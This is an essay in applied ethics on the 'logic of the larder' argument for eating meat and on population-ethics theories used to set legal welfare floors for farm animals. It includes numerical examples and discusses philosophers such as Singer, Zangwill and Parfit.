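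The philosopher Peter Singer sided with Salt in 1975 but later changed his mind. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) answers Salt by considering choices that affect which individuals will exist. If rich countries keep burning fossil fuels, people in later centuries will have much worse lives, though still worth living. But they will also be different people from those who would otherwise have existed, because the policy changes who meets and has children together. So none of them could complain that the policy made them worse off. Singer still thinks the policy is clearly wrong, and that we can explain why only by considering how well those other people would have lived.

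A chicken breeder might face a similar choice between a fast-growing breed that tends to go lame and a slower-growing one that stays sound. Neither choice makes any chicken worse off than it would have been, yet the sound breed is surely the better choice. This shows that Salt went too far in refusing to consider lives that may never happen. But it doesn't establish step 3, because in both examples somebody will exist either way and the question is who. A person could care a great deal about which chickens a farmer breeds and not mind if the farmer breeds none.

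Salt's second reply is that the animal never agreed to be killed in exchange for life. His pig tells the philosopher that nobody consulted its wishes about entering the world, "nor did I purchase life on condition of my own butchery." This reply challenges step 5, and it would stand even if existence were a great benefit.

In a later essay, Salt shows how much such an imaginary contract would allow. Fox-hunters claimed that the fox had an interest in fox-hunting, and vivisectors made the same case for breeding guinea pigs to experiment on. In an 1883 debate in the House of Commons, Sir Herbert Maxwell argued that a "blue rock" pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster replied, conclusively in Salt's view, that the House had to consider a blue rock that existed, not one that did not yet exist.

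A defender of meat-eating could answer that the argument never needed a contract. Few farmers can afford to keep pigs until they die of old age, so a life that ends in slaughter may be the only kind a farmed pig can have. Delon points out that modern versions of the argument assume something like this. The assumption is probably true of most farms, and it matters to whether there should be pig farms at all. But it only concerns what will happen to future pigs if people stop killing the present ones, and the present ones have no less interest in staying alive because of it. The farmer also decides what kinds of life are available. A farmer could limit the choice to life in a crate or no life, and if the crated pig's life were still barely worth living, the argument would justify that too.

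### Replacing one animal with another

Utilitarians have more reason than most people to take the larder argument seriously, because they may have to accept that a new pig's happiness can make up for what a killed pig loses. According to what Singer calls the replaceability argument, killing an animal is acceptable if another with an equally pleasant life takes its place.

Whether a utilitarian must accept this argument depends on whose welfare counts. On what Singer calls the total view, everyone's welfare counts, including that of beings created for human use. On the prior existence view, people should consider only beings that will exist regardless of what people decide. A pig not yet bred will exist only if people decide to breed it, so on this view its happiness can't compensate for any harm.

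Singer thinks the argument gives meat-eaters much less support than they want. It doesn't justify buying from factory farms, where animals' lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit. And if it is good to create happy lives, it would seem even better to replace nearly all human beings with a much larger number of happy mice. Someone who replies that happy people matter more than happy mice has a reason to favor eating plants, because most farmland could then support more people.

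Singer's most uncomfortable example involves organ donors. Parents have a clone made of each child and alter it as an embryo so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live happily, apart from other people, until somebody needs their organs. By Leslie Stephen's reasoning, no one has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clones. Singer doesn't see how anyone can accept the argument for pigs and reject it here, except by favouring human beings just because they are human. Zangwill, whose defence of meat-eating is discussed below, would distinguish the cases on the ground that human beings have special rights because they are rational. He extends these rights to many people with severe mental disabilities, but he would have to explain why they also cover a clone that will never reason.

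Singer thinks that whether one animal can replace another depends on self-awareness. A being that sees itself as existing over time can want to go on living, and killing it thwarts that wish. A merely conscious being has no such wish, so he thinks another animal's birth can make up for its death. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if utilitarians add up satisfied preferences, satisfying new preferences should be able to outweigh a frustrated wish to live. Singer replied that creating a preference in order to satisfy it achieves nothing in itself, as nobody makes themselves thirsty just because water is available. On his view, a new preference is a debit, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. The philosopher Leslie Francis points out in a comment on the chapter that enough satisfaction elsewhere could still outweigh an outstanding debit, unless debits have absolute weight.

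It is also unclear which farm animals would count as replaceable under Singer's criterion. Another comment gives the example of a cow crossing a field to reach better grass. If somebody kills her painlessly on the way, she never gets what she wanted, even though she has no idea of death. According to Delon, by 2011 Singer had given most farm animals the benefit of the doubt and credited even birds and fish with some ability to anticipate the future. He later came to think that only pleasure and pain matter, which led him to accept replaceability much more widely.

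Hare accepted replaceability and used it to defend humane farming. He thought people should usually follow simple moral rules but occasionally step back to ask which rules do the most good. He believed an outright ban on raising animals for food would fail this test, because a short happy life is better for an animal than none. He concluded that organic farming was permissible, and he may have thought it obligatory on poor land where crops won't grow. Gary Varner, who developed Hare's theory, would forbid killing sentient animals unnecessarily but allow small amounts of meat from grazing cattle. He also liked a proposal to restore large herds of bison to the Great Plains and slaughter them on the range.

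Delon doubts that people could live by these rules. Varner wants them to respect animals, but if the rules also let them kill one cow and replace it with another, they will come to regard cows as interchangeable. Singer (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, similarly worries about a slide back to factory farming, because people who think of pigs as a means to bacon are unlikely to scrutinize small changes in the pigs' living conditions that keep bacon cheap.

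A legal welfare floor would directly hinder this slide for as long as voters kept it in place. There is some evidence that meat-eaters will vote for such rules. Californians passed Proposition 12 by popular vote, and some of its supporters must have eaten meat, since Californians went on buying a lot of pork.

### Is eating meat a good deed?

Some writers have gone further than Hare and argued that people who care about animals should eat them. Hanson (2002), in *Why Meat is Moral, and Veggies are Immoral*, argues that farmers will kill the animals they already have whatever shoppers do, so buying pork affects only how many pigs they raise next. Without that demand, those future pigs would never exist, and there would be more asparagus instead. Hanson judges that most farm animals' lives are worth living because the animals would rather live than die, and he suggests that anyone who doubts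 this visit a farm.

An animal's failure to kill itself is poor evidence that its life is worth living. To kill herself, a hen would have to understand death and know how to bring it about, and a wish to go on living wouldn't show that her life as a whole was worth starting. Most of the farm-animal experts in Espinosa and Treich's survey thought the most intensively reared meat chickens had lives not worth living.

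Hanson's claim about land is doubtful too. He reasons that people who spend less on meat spend the savings on other food, so the amount of farmland hardly changes. But a dollar's worth of pork may not take up the same amount of land as a dollar's worth of asparagus, since pigs eat crops that also need land.

He does encourage shoppers to pay a little more for meat from animals that lived better, but he considers this an extra kindness and doesn't think it cruel to decline. So once an animal's life is above zero, he treats any further improvement as optional, whereas a regulator who sets a floor at 5 or 10 requires improvement up to that level.

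The philosopher Nick Zangwill claims that people have a duty to eat meat because people and domesticated animals have benefited each other for thousands of years. He thinks this history creates obligations like those we have to friends or elderly parents, though he admits that we don't usually eat either. He limits the duty to animals whose lives are good overall, such as New Zealand sheep that graze outdoors, and estimates that these account for at least about 5% of meat production. Kappes (2022), in *Feeding Trolls*, complains that Zangwill gives hardly any support for this figure and writes elsewhere as if the argument covered meat in general.

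Zangwill, in *Our Moral Duty to Eat Meat—Corrigendum*, repeats his charge that animal advocates care about animals' pain but not their happiness. That is a reasonable objection to anyone who counts only suffering, but it doesn't establish a duty to eat animals. Kappes argues that if a shared history obliges us to maintain a relationship that benefits both sides, we could do so by keeping animals without slaughtering them. Zangwill thinks that, as the world is, large numbers of animals will benefit only if people eat them. He may well be right about the numbers, but he also says that his argument is not about producing as many happy animals as possible, so it is odd that the argument depends so much on numbers.

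Adrian Kreutz, writing on Oxford University's practical ethics blog, raises a more basic doubt about whether a merely possible life has any moral weight. Zangwill can partly avoid this objection, because he says we owe the duty to existing animals because of what the practice did for them and their ancestors.

Zangwill also answers Salt's pig. He imagines an animal that can suddenly reason and speak for an hour, and uses the hour to protest against being slaughtered. Zangwill would call it a selfish free rider, because it owes its life to a practice that benefits many other animals and wants an exemption that would end the practice if every animal had one. He compares this to dodging taxes.

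But a taxpayer can vote, argue about the rate or move abroad, and still uses the roads after paying. The animal had no say in the practice and can't benefit from it after being killed. The accusation of free riding would also fit almost any use of animals that gives them lives worth living. For instance, a pigeon bred for a shooting match would be a free rider if it escaped being shot.

### Does less meat mean fewer animals?

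The argument so far has assumed step 1. In 2005 Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan challenged steps 1 and 2. According to *Logic of the larder*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, they replied that many animals on factory farms have lives that are bad overall. They also argued that farming displaces more wild animals than the number of farm animals it adds, so there might be more animals if people ate less meat. Finally, they argued that even if eating meat did help animals on balance, there would be cheaper ways to help them.

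*Vegan advocacy and pessimism about wild animal welfare* (Shulman 2013) examines whether raising livestock reduces the number of wild animals. Growing feed for livestock takes land, and plants on cultivated land produce about 650 grams of carbon per square metre each year, compared with 1,250 in temperate forest and 2,000 in tropical rainforest. People and their livestock also eat much of what the crops produce, which leaves less for wild animals. One reader objected that temperate grassland is about as productive as cropland, and that new fields in the United States are more likely to replace grassland than forest. If so, the loss of wild animals there would be smaller.

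The answer also depends on which animals count. If only birds and mammals do, eating chicken increases the total number of animals while eating other meats reduces it, according to a comment under the article on Matheny and Chan's calculations. If insects count equally, the effects on farm animals hardly matter because insects outnumber all other animals. Shulman considers weighting animals by the mass of their nervous systems, which is over 400 grams for a cow and a few grams for a chicken. Wild animals may still outweigh farm animals in total, but almost entirely because of invertebrates, and many people doubt that small invertebrates feel anything. If those are excluded, the effects on farm animals matter most.

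Matheny and Chan assumed that wild animals' lives are worth living. Some animal advocates believe they are not, because most wild animals die very young. Shulman points out that on this view, displacing wild animals counts in favour of eating meat. He doesn't take a side, and notes that even a short-lived animal spends little of its life dying.

The table shows the possibilities if eating less meat means fewer farm animals and more wild ones, and if an extra good life is a gain and an extra bad one a loss. Salt would not have accepted the second assumption.

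| Lives on farms | Lives in the wild | What happens if people eat less meat |
|---|---|---|
| bad | good | a gain on farms and a gain in the wild |
| bad | bad | a gain on farms and a loss in the wild |
| good | good | a loss on farms and a gain in the wild |
| good | bad | a loss on farms and a loss in the wild |

### What a welfare floor changes

If a law guaranteed every farm animal a life worth living, step 2 of the larder argument would be true, and only the bottom two rows of the table would remain. Critics could no longer reply that farm animals' lives are bad. Singer begins with that reply, as do Matheny and Chan, and it is the reason Zangwill limits the duty he defends to a small share of the meat people eat.

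Wild animals would still be a difficulty, perhaps a larger one, because farm animals given more space or longer lives are likely to need more land. Otherwise, the dispute would be about questions that no improvement in farming can settle, namely whether creating an animal benefits it and whether this would make killing it acceptable.

The larder argument can also be used against the guarantee. In the earlier numerical example, raising the floor from 5 to 10 reduces the number of animals from 40 to 20. If a life at 5 benefits the animal that lives it, legislators who raise the floor are withholding that benefit from twenty animals so that the other twenty can live at 10. Stephen's reasoning would imply that pigs have a stronger interest than anyone in cheap housing, because farmers raise more pigs when housing costs less. A farm lobby could make the same argument against every improvement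 above the zero level.

The argument doesn't support farmers who oppose a floor of 0, because in the example that floor prevents only bad lives. Above 0, the argument has implications that the people who use it may not like. If twenty missing animals are a reason to keep the floor at 5, they are also a reason to eat more meat from farms that meet it, and to subsidise those farms so they can breed more. Similarly, vegetarians who say that nobody is worse off when a farmer breeds no pigs can't also complain about the missing pigs when a new floor drives a good farm out of business, though they can still regret what happens to the farmer.

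### From benefit to permission

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from treating three claims as if they were one:

- Existence benefits the animal.
- A good life makes the world better.
- Whoever gave the animal its life may kill it or treat it badly.

One can accept that good lives make the world better and still deny that existence benefits anyone. Zangwill's main argument does this. He thinks the existence of a happy sheep is simply good, and need not be good *for* the sheep or anybody else. This avoids Salt's first reply, because it doesn't compare the sheep's life with non-existence. Whether good lives add value in this way is one of the main disagreements in population ethics.

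Neither claim gives anyone permission to kill the animal. Someone who saves a stranger from drowning gives him a larger and much less disputable benefit than any farmer gives a pig, but still may not keep him as a servant. The rescuer can't justify servitude by saying it is better than drowning, because the stranger is no longer in danger of drowning.

The same is true of a hen once she is alive. Take the earlier hen, whose life so far adds up to 3 and would reach 8 if the farmer let her live. If existence can benefit an animal, a life of 3 may be better for her than none, which bears on whether the farmer should have bred her. But when the farmer decides whether to kill her, the choice is between 3 and 8, and killing her deprives her of 5. Likewise, if the farmer keeps her in a worse barn to save money, she is worse off than she would be in a good one, even if her life is still better for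 her than never existing.

The value that the hen's life adds to the world doesn't justify the farmer in killing her either, unless he also assumes that total welfare is all that matters. On that view, he may kill her if an equally happy hen replaces her and nobody else is made worse off. But this permission depends on the replacement, not on his having bred her. A stranger could kill her under the same conditions, and the farmer could not if he didn't plan to replace her.

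A farmer can therefore object to a high welfare floor on the grounds that it will mean fewer animals, which may be a loss, but not on the grounds that the hens owe him their lives and should put up with the old barn.

A welfare floor can still allow a farmer to kill an animal that has good life ahead of it. If the floor is 5 and a hen's life so far adds up to 6, the farmer can slaughter her without breaking the rule, even if she would otherwise have had two more units of good life. Anyone who thinks this wrongs her would need a separate rule against slaughter. Since few farmers could afford to keep animals they weren't allowed to kill, that rule would probably prevent far more animals from existing than the floor does.

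## Is a smaller, better-off population worse than a larger one?

In the earlier example, a legislature that raises the floor from 5 to 10 gets twenty beings at a welfare of 10 instead of forty at 5. Total welfare is 200 either way. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how to compare populations of different sizes, and the main theories of population ethics differ on that.

### How the theories rank the floors

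On the total view, the better population is the one with more total welfare. The floors of 5 and 10 therefore tie, but a floor between them does slightly better. At 7.5, the creator makes thirty beings, whose welfare adds up to 225.

On the average view, the population with more welfare per being is better. Every being in the example gets exactly the floor, so the average rises with the floor as long as anyone exists. At a floor of 14.75, a being costs 99, exactly what the first one is worth to the creator, so the creator makes one. At any higher floor the creator makes nobody, so there is no average.

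A third group of theories comes from *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (Blackorby and Donaldson, 1984). The simplest version subtracts a fixed critical level from each being's welfare and adds up the results, so an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above that level. With a critical level of 0, this is the total view. With a critical level of 5, forty beings at welfare 5 add up to 0, and twenty at 10 add up to 20 × (10 − 5) = 100, the most that any floor in the example can achieve.

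The procreation asymmetry is the view that there is reason not to create a miserable being but no reason, for its own sake, to create a happy one. It doesn't rank every pair of populations. Any floor of 0 or more satisfies it, including a floor so high that nobody exists, because they all prevent miserable lives.

Finally, sufficientarians think that what matters is whether everyone has enough. On the simplest such view, only shortfalls below some level count, and the best population is the one with the smallest total shortfall. If a welfare level of 10 is enough, thirty beings at 7.5 have a total shortfall of 75. An empty world has no shortfall, so it is better on this view.

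The table counts only the created beings and leaves out the creator's gain.

| Floor | Beings | Total welfare | Total above a critical level of 5 | Average welfare | Beings with lives below zero | Total shortfall below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | −400 | −800 | −5 | 80 | 1,200 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 | −300 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 200 |
| 7.5 | 30 | 225 | 75 | 7.5 | 0 | 75 |
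| 10 | 20 | 200 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 14.75 | 1 | 14.75 | 9.75 | 14.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

Having no floor is the worst option on every theory. Any floor of 0 or higher satisfies the asymmetry, and on every other theory the best floor is 7.5 or higher. So a legislature concerned only with the created beings could raise the floor to 7.5 before it had to choose between theories of population ethics.

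Espinosa and Treich find a similar pattern for their levy on meat. On the total view, the right levy on each animal is the negative of its lifetime welfare, so a producer receives a subsidy of 3 for an animal with a lifetime welfare of 3. With a critical level of 5, the subsidy becomes a tax of 2. On the average view, taken across humans and animals together, the levy is a tax whenever humans are better off than the animals. The total view is the most favourable of these to creating animals, but even on that view a welfare floor well above zero can be justified despite reducing their number.

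### How high should the floor be?

Let *N* be the number of beings the creator makes at a floor *f*, and let *c* be the critical level. The value of the population is *N* × (*f* − *c*). Raising the floor increases *f* − *c* but reduces *N*. The floor should rise until a 1% increase in *f* − *c* would reduce *N* by 1%, and beyond that point it is too high.

The product peaks where its derivative, *N* + *N′*(*f* − *c*), is zero. In the example *N* = 60 − 4*f*, so the best floor is 7.5 + *c*/2, which is 7.5 on the total view and 10 with a critical level of 5. As a check on the second figure, raising the floor from 10 to 10.05 increases *f* − *c* from 5 to 5.05, a gain of 1%, and reduces the population of twenty by 0.2, a loss of 1%.

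For lives below the critical level, raising the floor involves no trade-off. It makes each life less bad and reduces the number of these lives, and both are improvements.

The best floor depends heavily on what welfare costs. If a unit of welfare cost the creator 1 instead of 4, the best floor on the total view would be 30 instead of 7.5, and the creator would still make thirty beings. Stronger demand also raises the best floor. If the *n*th being were worth 200 − *n*, the best floor would be 20 and the creator would make eighty beings. But if the population were a thousand times larger at every floor, the best floor would not change, because raising the floor would still reduce the population by the same percentage.

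If hens' lives are above the critical level, a 1% fall in their number would roughly cancel the gain from an improvement that raises *f* − *c* by 1%. If people buy 0.2% fewer eggs for each 1% rise in price, the improvement would have to raise egg prices by 5% to cut purchases by 1%. For pork, the earlier figures imply that purchases fall by about 0.9% for each 1% rise in price, so a price rise of about 1.1% would be enough. Numbers of animals may not follow purchases exactly, and nobody has a reliable measure of *f* − *c*. Still, a regulator could apparently require much costlier improvements for hens than for pigs before the loss from having fewer animals outweighed the gain in welfare.

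The rule may not yet apply to many farm animals, because their welfare may be below zero. Espinosa and Treich estimate animals' welfare by scoring how badly their conditions violate five freedoms, such as freedom from hunger and from pain, and weighting the score by the number of neurons in the relevant part of the brain. In standard French systems, chickens and pigs are so far below zero that the levy can exceed 50 euros per kilogram of meat. Cows from beef herds are above zero and qualify for a subsidy. These results depend on where Espinosa and Treich set zero, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

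The rule assumes that creators provide no more than the minimum, that the number of beings changes smoothly with the floor, and that nobody switches to beings the floor doesn't cover. The second assumption fails for the earlier creator who wanted exactly ten beings. In that case, no floor satisfies the 1% condition, and the best floor on the total view is 15, the highest at which the creator still makes all ten.

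The rule also ignores the creator's gain, and counting it can change which floor is best. If a unit of the creator's gain counts as much as a unit of a being's welfare, having no floor is best, because 3,160 − 400 = 2,760 is more than the sum at any floor in the table. If a unit of a being's welfare counts ten times as much, a floor of 5 gives 780 + 2,000 = 2,780, slightly more than the 2,685 at a floor of 7.5. So someone can accept the total view, care about the beings, and still want a floor lower than 7.5 for the creator's sake.

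Giving more weight to beings' welfare can favor creating more of them. In their 2020 article, Espinosa and Treich show that the more an animal's welfare counts, the more meat people should eat if its life is worth living, and the less they should eat if it isn't.

### Bills of rights for farm animals

Blackorby and Donaldson (1992) introduced critical levels to the economics of farming in *Pigs and Guinea Pigs*. They observed that most writing on the ethics of using animals focused on how much the animals suffer, but that farming and research also bring large numbers of animals into existence. Their model adds human and animal welfare with equal weight and applies a critical level to extra lives.

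Carlier and Treich (2020), in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics*, describe a model in which people eat either grain or animals, and the animals eat grain. People can give an animal more grain than it needs to survive, which improves its life but not its meat, and leaves less grain for people. Nobody in an unregulated market has any reason to do this, so the animals get only enough to survive.

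Several outcomes can be best, depending on the circumstances. In one, people eat a lot of meat and the animals' welfare stays at the minimum. In another, everyone is vegetarian and there are no farm animals.

Blackorby and Donaldson conclude that even when it is morally acceptable to use animals, an unregulated market produces too many of them for food. Farmers compare what people will pay for meat with what it costs to produce, and leave the pig's own life out of the sum. If a pig on minimal rations has a life below the critical level, each extra pig makes the world worse in a way that nobody pays for. (If its life were above the critical level, the same reasoning would imply that farmers bred too few.)

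Economists usually propose a tax, but a tax on meat would not improve the remaining animals' lives. Suppose a government in the numerical example charges the creator 60 for each being and sets no floor. Each being costs 20 + 60 = 80, so the creator makes twenty and keeps them all at a welfare of −5. A floor of 10 also raises the cost to 80 and leads to twenty beings, but the creator spends the 60 on their welfare, so they live at 10. On the total view, the outcome is worth −100 under the tax and 200 under the floor. With a critical level of 5, the figures are −200 and 100.

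For this reason, Blackorby and Donaldson think "bills of rights" for farm animals and standards for the treatment of laboratory animals are necessary. Boyle (2008), in *The Dog That Doesn't Bark*, makes the same point about taxes, and adds that governments are very unlikely to spend the revenue on the animals. But enforcing a bill of rights requires inspectors, and Boyle reports that New Zealand's agriculture ministry had five for animal welfare, one for every 10 million animals.

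Carlier and Treich think few people would accept a model in which a rat counts as much as a human. They suggest giving species different weights, which would change how much human loss a given improvement could justify. The argument for a bill of rights would still hold as long as animals had some weight and their welfare was worth improving, because a tax still wouldn't improve the welfare of the animals that remained.

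### The repugnant and sadistic conclusions

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies that enough lives barely worth living are better than any number of excellent ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Twenty beings with welfare of 10 each have a total of 200, so on this view 20,001 beings at 0.01 each would be better, with a total of 200.01. Espinosa and Treich point out that the total view could favour producing an enormous quantity of meat just to fill the world with farm animals whose lives were barely worth living.

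The total view does not support this in the numerical example. At a floor of 0.01, the creator would make fewer than sixty beings, with a total welfare of less than 1, because it has no use for more. The conclusion becomes a practical worry if beings are so cheap and demand so responsive that each 1% cut in the floor increases their number by more than 1%. On the total view, the best floor would then be as close to zero as the legislature can set it.

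Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. They argue that people can't properly imagine very large numbers, and that anyone who pictures a life at a welfare level of 0.01 is probably picturing a bad life. They have a point, since a life barely above zero contains more good than bad by definition. But it's hard to believe that the world would be better if everything excellent in it disappeared, as long as it contained enough beings whose lives were barely worth living.

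Economists have proposed a critical level because it blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, as Subramanian (2023) notes in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics*. With a critical level of 5, each being at 0.01 counts for −4.99, so adding more of them lowers the total. A milder version remains, because 10,001 beings at 5.01 still count as better than twenty at 10. Whether that is repugnant depends on how good a life at 5 is.

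A positive critical level implies what the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add miserable beings than happy ones. With a critical level of 5, adding ten beings at welfare 3 counts for 10 × (3 − 5) = −20, while adding one being at −10 counts for only −10 − 5 = −15. On this view, creating the one miserable being is better than creating ten beings with lives worth living. Raising the critical level makes the repugnant conclusion milder but the sadistic conclusion worse, because adding miserable beings can then be better than adding beings with even better lives.

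A welfare floor can keep the sadistic conclusion from guiding decisions. If the floor is absolute and set at 0 or more, creating the being at −10 is not permitted, and the critical level only helps to choose among the remaining options. The sadistic conclusion still counts against the theory as an account of which worlds are better, but with such a floor, someone who finds critical levels useful for setting floors won't be led to create miserable beings.

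The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion but has worse problems. It implies that one being at 14.75 is better than a million at 14.74. It also favours adding miserable beings to a world where the others are even more miserable, since adding eighty beings at −4 to eighty at −5 raises the average to −4.5. The view also implies the sadistic conclusion. Adding one being at −10 to twenty at 10 reduces the average to about 9, while adding a hundred beings at 0.01 reduces it to about 1.7, so the view favours adding the being at −10.

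The best outcome also depends on who is included in the average. The average in the table covers only the created beings, so the best outcome is one very happy being. If it also included a large human population with a welfare of 50, creating any being below 50 would lower the average, and the best floor would be one that stopped creation altogether. The case for creating a hen would then depend on how well people on another continent are doing, which is odd.

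The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise, which Espinosa and Treich also apply to meat. It multiplies average welfare by a number that grows with the population, but more and more slowly. If that number is the square root of the population, the best floor in the example is 10, with twenty beings. But the compromise still leads to the sadistic conclusion. With the square root, adding the one being at −10 to twenty at 10 ranks far above adding the hundred at 0.01.

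### Can anyone justify the asymmetry?

If the procreation asymmetry is right, it is no loss that some beings are never created, and the incentive to create fewer of them, which worries critics of welfare floors, harms only creators and their customers. Many people find the asymmetry obvious. Hardly anyone thinks that a couple who decide against having a child have failed to do something good for that child, but most would think it wrong to conceive a child knowing that its life would be nothing but pain.

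The philosopher Jan Narveson defended the view that we have a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. He argued in the 1960s and 1970s that morality is about making people happy, not about making happy people. If a couple has a miserable child, the child suffers because of what they did. If they don't have a happy child, nobody misses out. This seems right, but it compares creating the miserable child with not creating the happy one. If they do have the happy child, the child enjoys life because of what they did, and Narveson needs to explain why that isn't a reason to have the child.

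Jeff McMahan, who named the asymmetry, also pointed out that the good things in a life must matter to whether we should create it. Every life contains some suffering, so if only suffering counted, it would be wrong to have any child. Happiness must therefore be able to cancel out suffering. But then defenders of the asymmetry have to explain why happiness stops counting once it has cancelled all the suffering, however much is left over.

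The philosopher John Broome argued that the asymmetry is hard even to state as a claim about which outcomes are better. For example, three farms could be identical except for one possible hen. She doesn't exist on the first, has a welfare level of 3 on the second, and 8 on the third. If adding a happy hen makes the world neither better nor worse, the second and third farms both seem exactly as good as the first, which would make them equally good. But the third is clearly better than the second, because the same hen has a better life there.

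Frick's Threshold Requirement avoids this problem because it does not rank outcomes as better or worse. Someone might doubt his comparison with promising, because a kept promise adds nothing good to the world beyond what was promised, whereas happiness seems good in itself. The requirement also gives a legislature little help with the original question, since floors of 0, 5, 10 and 15 all meet it. The legislature would have to choose among them on other grounds, such as the creator's interests, which favour the lowest.

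Espinosa and Treich describe critical-level utilitarianism as robust to the asymmetry, but it only partly agrees with it. If the critical level is 5, there is no reason to create a hen whose welfare level would be 3. But a hen at 8 still makes the world better just by existing, which the asymmetry denies.

### Why every theory has a cost

Arrhenius proved that, given some modest assumptions, every theory has at least one of these implications. Parfit and others had already developed a simpler argument that shows the basic difficulty.

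Suppose there are twenty beings, each with a welfare level of 10. If we raise them to 11 and add eighty others at 1, the first twenty are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so this looks like an improvement. If we then make all hundred beings equal at 4, total welfare rises from 300 to 400, the average rises from 3 to 4, and the inequality disappears, so this also looks like an improvement. It seems to follow that a hundred beings at 4 are better than twenty at 10.

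We can repeat the same two steps by raising the hundred to 5 and adding nine hundred people at 0.5, then bringing everyone to 1. Enough rounds produce a vast population with lives barely worth living, which is supposed to be better than the original twenty people.

To avoid the repugnant conclusion, one has to reject one of the steps or deny that together they imply it. A supporter of the average view rejects the first step, because the newcomers bring the average down from 10 to about 3. So does anyone with a critical level of 5, since the eighty lives at 1 count for −320 in total. A defender of the asymmetry could accept both steps and still deny that the hundred at 4 are better than the twenty at 10, because the original twenty would lose 6 each. But this means denying that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first is better than the third.

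In 2000, Arrhenius published a proof that any ranking of populations based only on welfare must imply the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or the anti-egalitarian conclusion if it meets three conditions that most people would find reasonable. Under the anti-egalitarian conclusion, a population can be worse than another of the same size even though everyone in it is equally well off and its total welfare is higher. One of the three conditions is that if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better. He later proved similar results from weaker conditions.

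These theorems mean that one repugnant implication is not enough to refute a theory, because its rivals have objectionable implications too. They don't show that all theories are equally bad, or that population ethics is nonsense. A legislature can't wait for a theory that nobody objects to before it decides on a floor.

### Enough, and the option of not deciding

The sufficientarian view in the table is crude, since it ranks no population above an empty one. A farm with a billion hens at 100 and one at 9.9 would be worse than no hens. Economists have developed more careful versions. *Critical-level Sufficientarianism* (Kamaga, Cato and Bossert, 2021) characterises a class of principles based on gains and losses measured from a threshold. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) treats the threshold for having enough and the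 critical level for adding a life as separate parameters.

The simplest principle of this kind ranks outcomes first by the total shortfall of beings below the threshold, and then, only if the shortfalls are equal, by the total welfare above it. With both settings at 10, every floor of 10 or more produces no shortfall. Among these, a floor of 12.5 gives the most welfare above the threshold, with ten beings each 2.5 above it. An empty world, which was among the best outcomes on the crude view, no longer is.

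It is still better than thirty beings at 7.5, and the billion happy hens still can't make up for the one at 9.9, because the first step always takes priority. In *The Sufficientarian Alternative*, Zameska (2021) defends a revised view with this kind of strict priority and argues that it does better in population ethics than its rivals. That may be true of a threshold near zero, where a shortfall means a life not worth living. It is much harder to believe at 10, unless a life at 9.9 lacks something that no amount of happiness elsewhere could outweigh.

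Another response is to accept that some pairs of populations cannot be ranked. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, describes views that replace the critical level with a range. Adding a life above the range makes the world better, but if the life is within the range, the result is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the original. Thornley criticises both critical-level and critical-range views. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, propose a more general approach, in which one population is at least as good as another only if its critical-level utilitarian value is higher by some margin. The margin can depend on how much the two populations differ in size.

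With a critical level of 5, twenty beings at 10 are worth 100 and thirty at 7.5 are worth 75. If the required margin is 3 for each being by which the populations differ, the gap of 25 falls short of the 30 needed, so neither population is better. This margin is equivalent to a critical range from 2 to 8. In the example, it rules out every floor below 8.5 or above 11.5. The floors between, which result in populations of 26 down to 14, are unranked, and a legislature could choose among them on other grounds, such as cost.

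Broome objects that such ranges can prevent real harms from making an outcome worse. Suppose the range is 2 to 8, and a farmer adds thirty hens at 5 but, to make room, makes an existing hen worse off by 10. Harming her is bad and adding the others is supposed to be neutral, so the two changes together ought to be bad. But the theory implies that the result is neither better nor worse, because the thirty new lives are enough to make the comparison uncertain. Anyone who sets a floor using a critical range would therefore need a separate rule to stop creators from offsetting harm to existing beings by making new ones.

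## Is it wrong to create a being below the floor if it would otherwise never exist?

In the numerical example, the creator makes fifty beings if the floor is 2.5 and forty if it is 5. Suppose the law sets the floor at 5, but the creator ignores it and makes fifty beings at 2.5. Forty of them have an obvious complaint, because a law-abiding creator would have made them anyway and kept them at 5. The other ten would never have existed if the creator had obeyed the law, and their lives are worth living, so it is hard to say what they could complain about.

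The same difficulty applies to every floor above zero but not to a floor of zero, because a being at −5 can complain that its life is bad for it.

### The slave child and the non-identity problem

Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* starts from the fact that which people will exist depends heavily on the conditions in which they are conceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes his best-known case, in which a wealthy man offers a couple $50,000 for a child to keep as a slave. The couple sign a binding contract, conceive the child and hand it over at birth. The child suffers, but its life is worth living.

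Most people would say that the couple have done something terrible to the child. But this child would not exist without the contract, because the couple would have had no child or would have conceived one at a different moment, from a different egg and sperm.

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, shows how common the difficulty is. He claims that a person would never have existed if their parents had not conceived them within a month of when they did. A 14-year-old girl who has a baby gives it a bad start in life, but if she waits several years, she will have a different baby. In Parfit's other main example, a community uses up its natural resources. As in Singer's fossil fuel case, the people who live worse lives centuries later would never have existed under a different policy.

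These cases are a problem because three plausible claims conflict:

- An act is wrong only if it is bad for someone.
- An act isn't bad for someone whose life is worth living and who would never have existed without it.
- The couple and the girl act wrongly, even if nobody else is worse off.

The philosopher David Boonin rejects the last claim. He thinks that low welfare usually means somebody has made a person worse off, and that we wrongly assume the same in unusual cases where it is false. This may explain some people's reactions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers who have the distinction clearly in mind still think it is wrong to deplete the resources.

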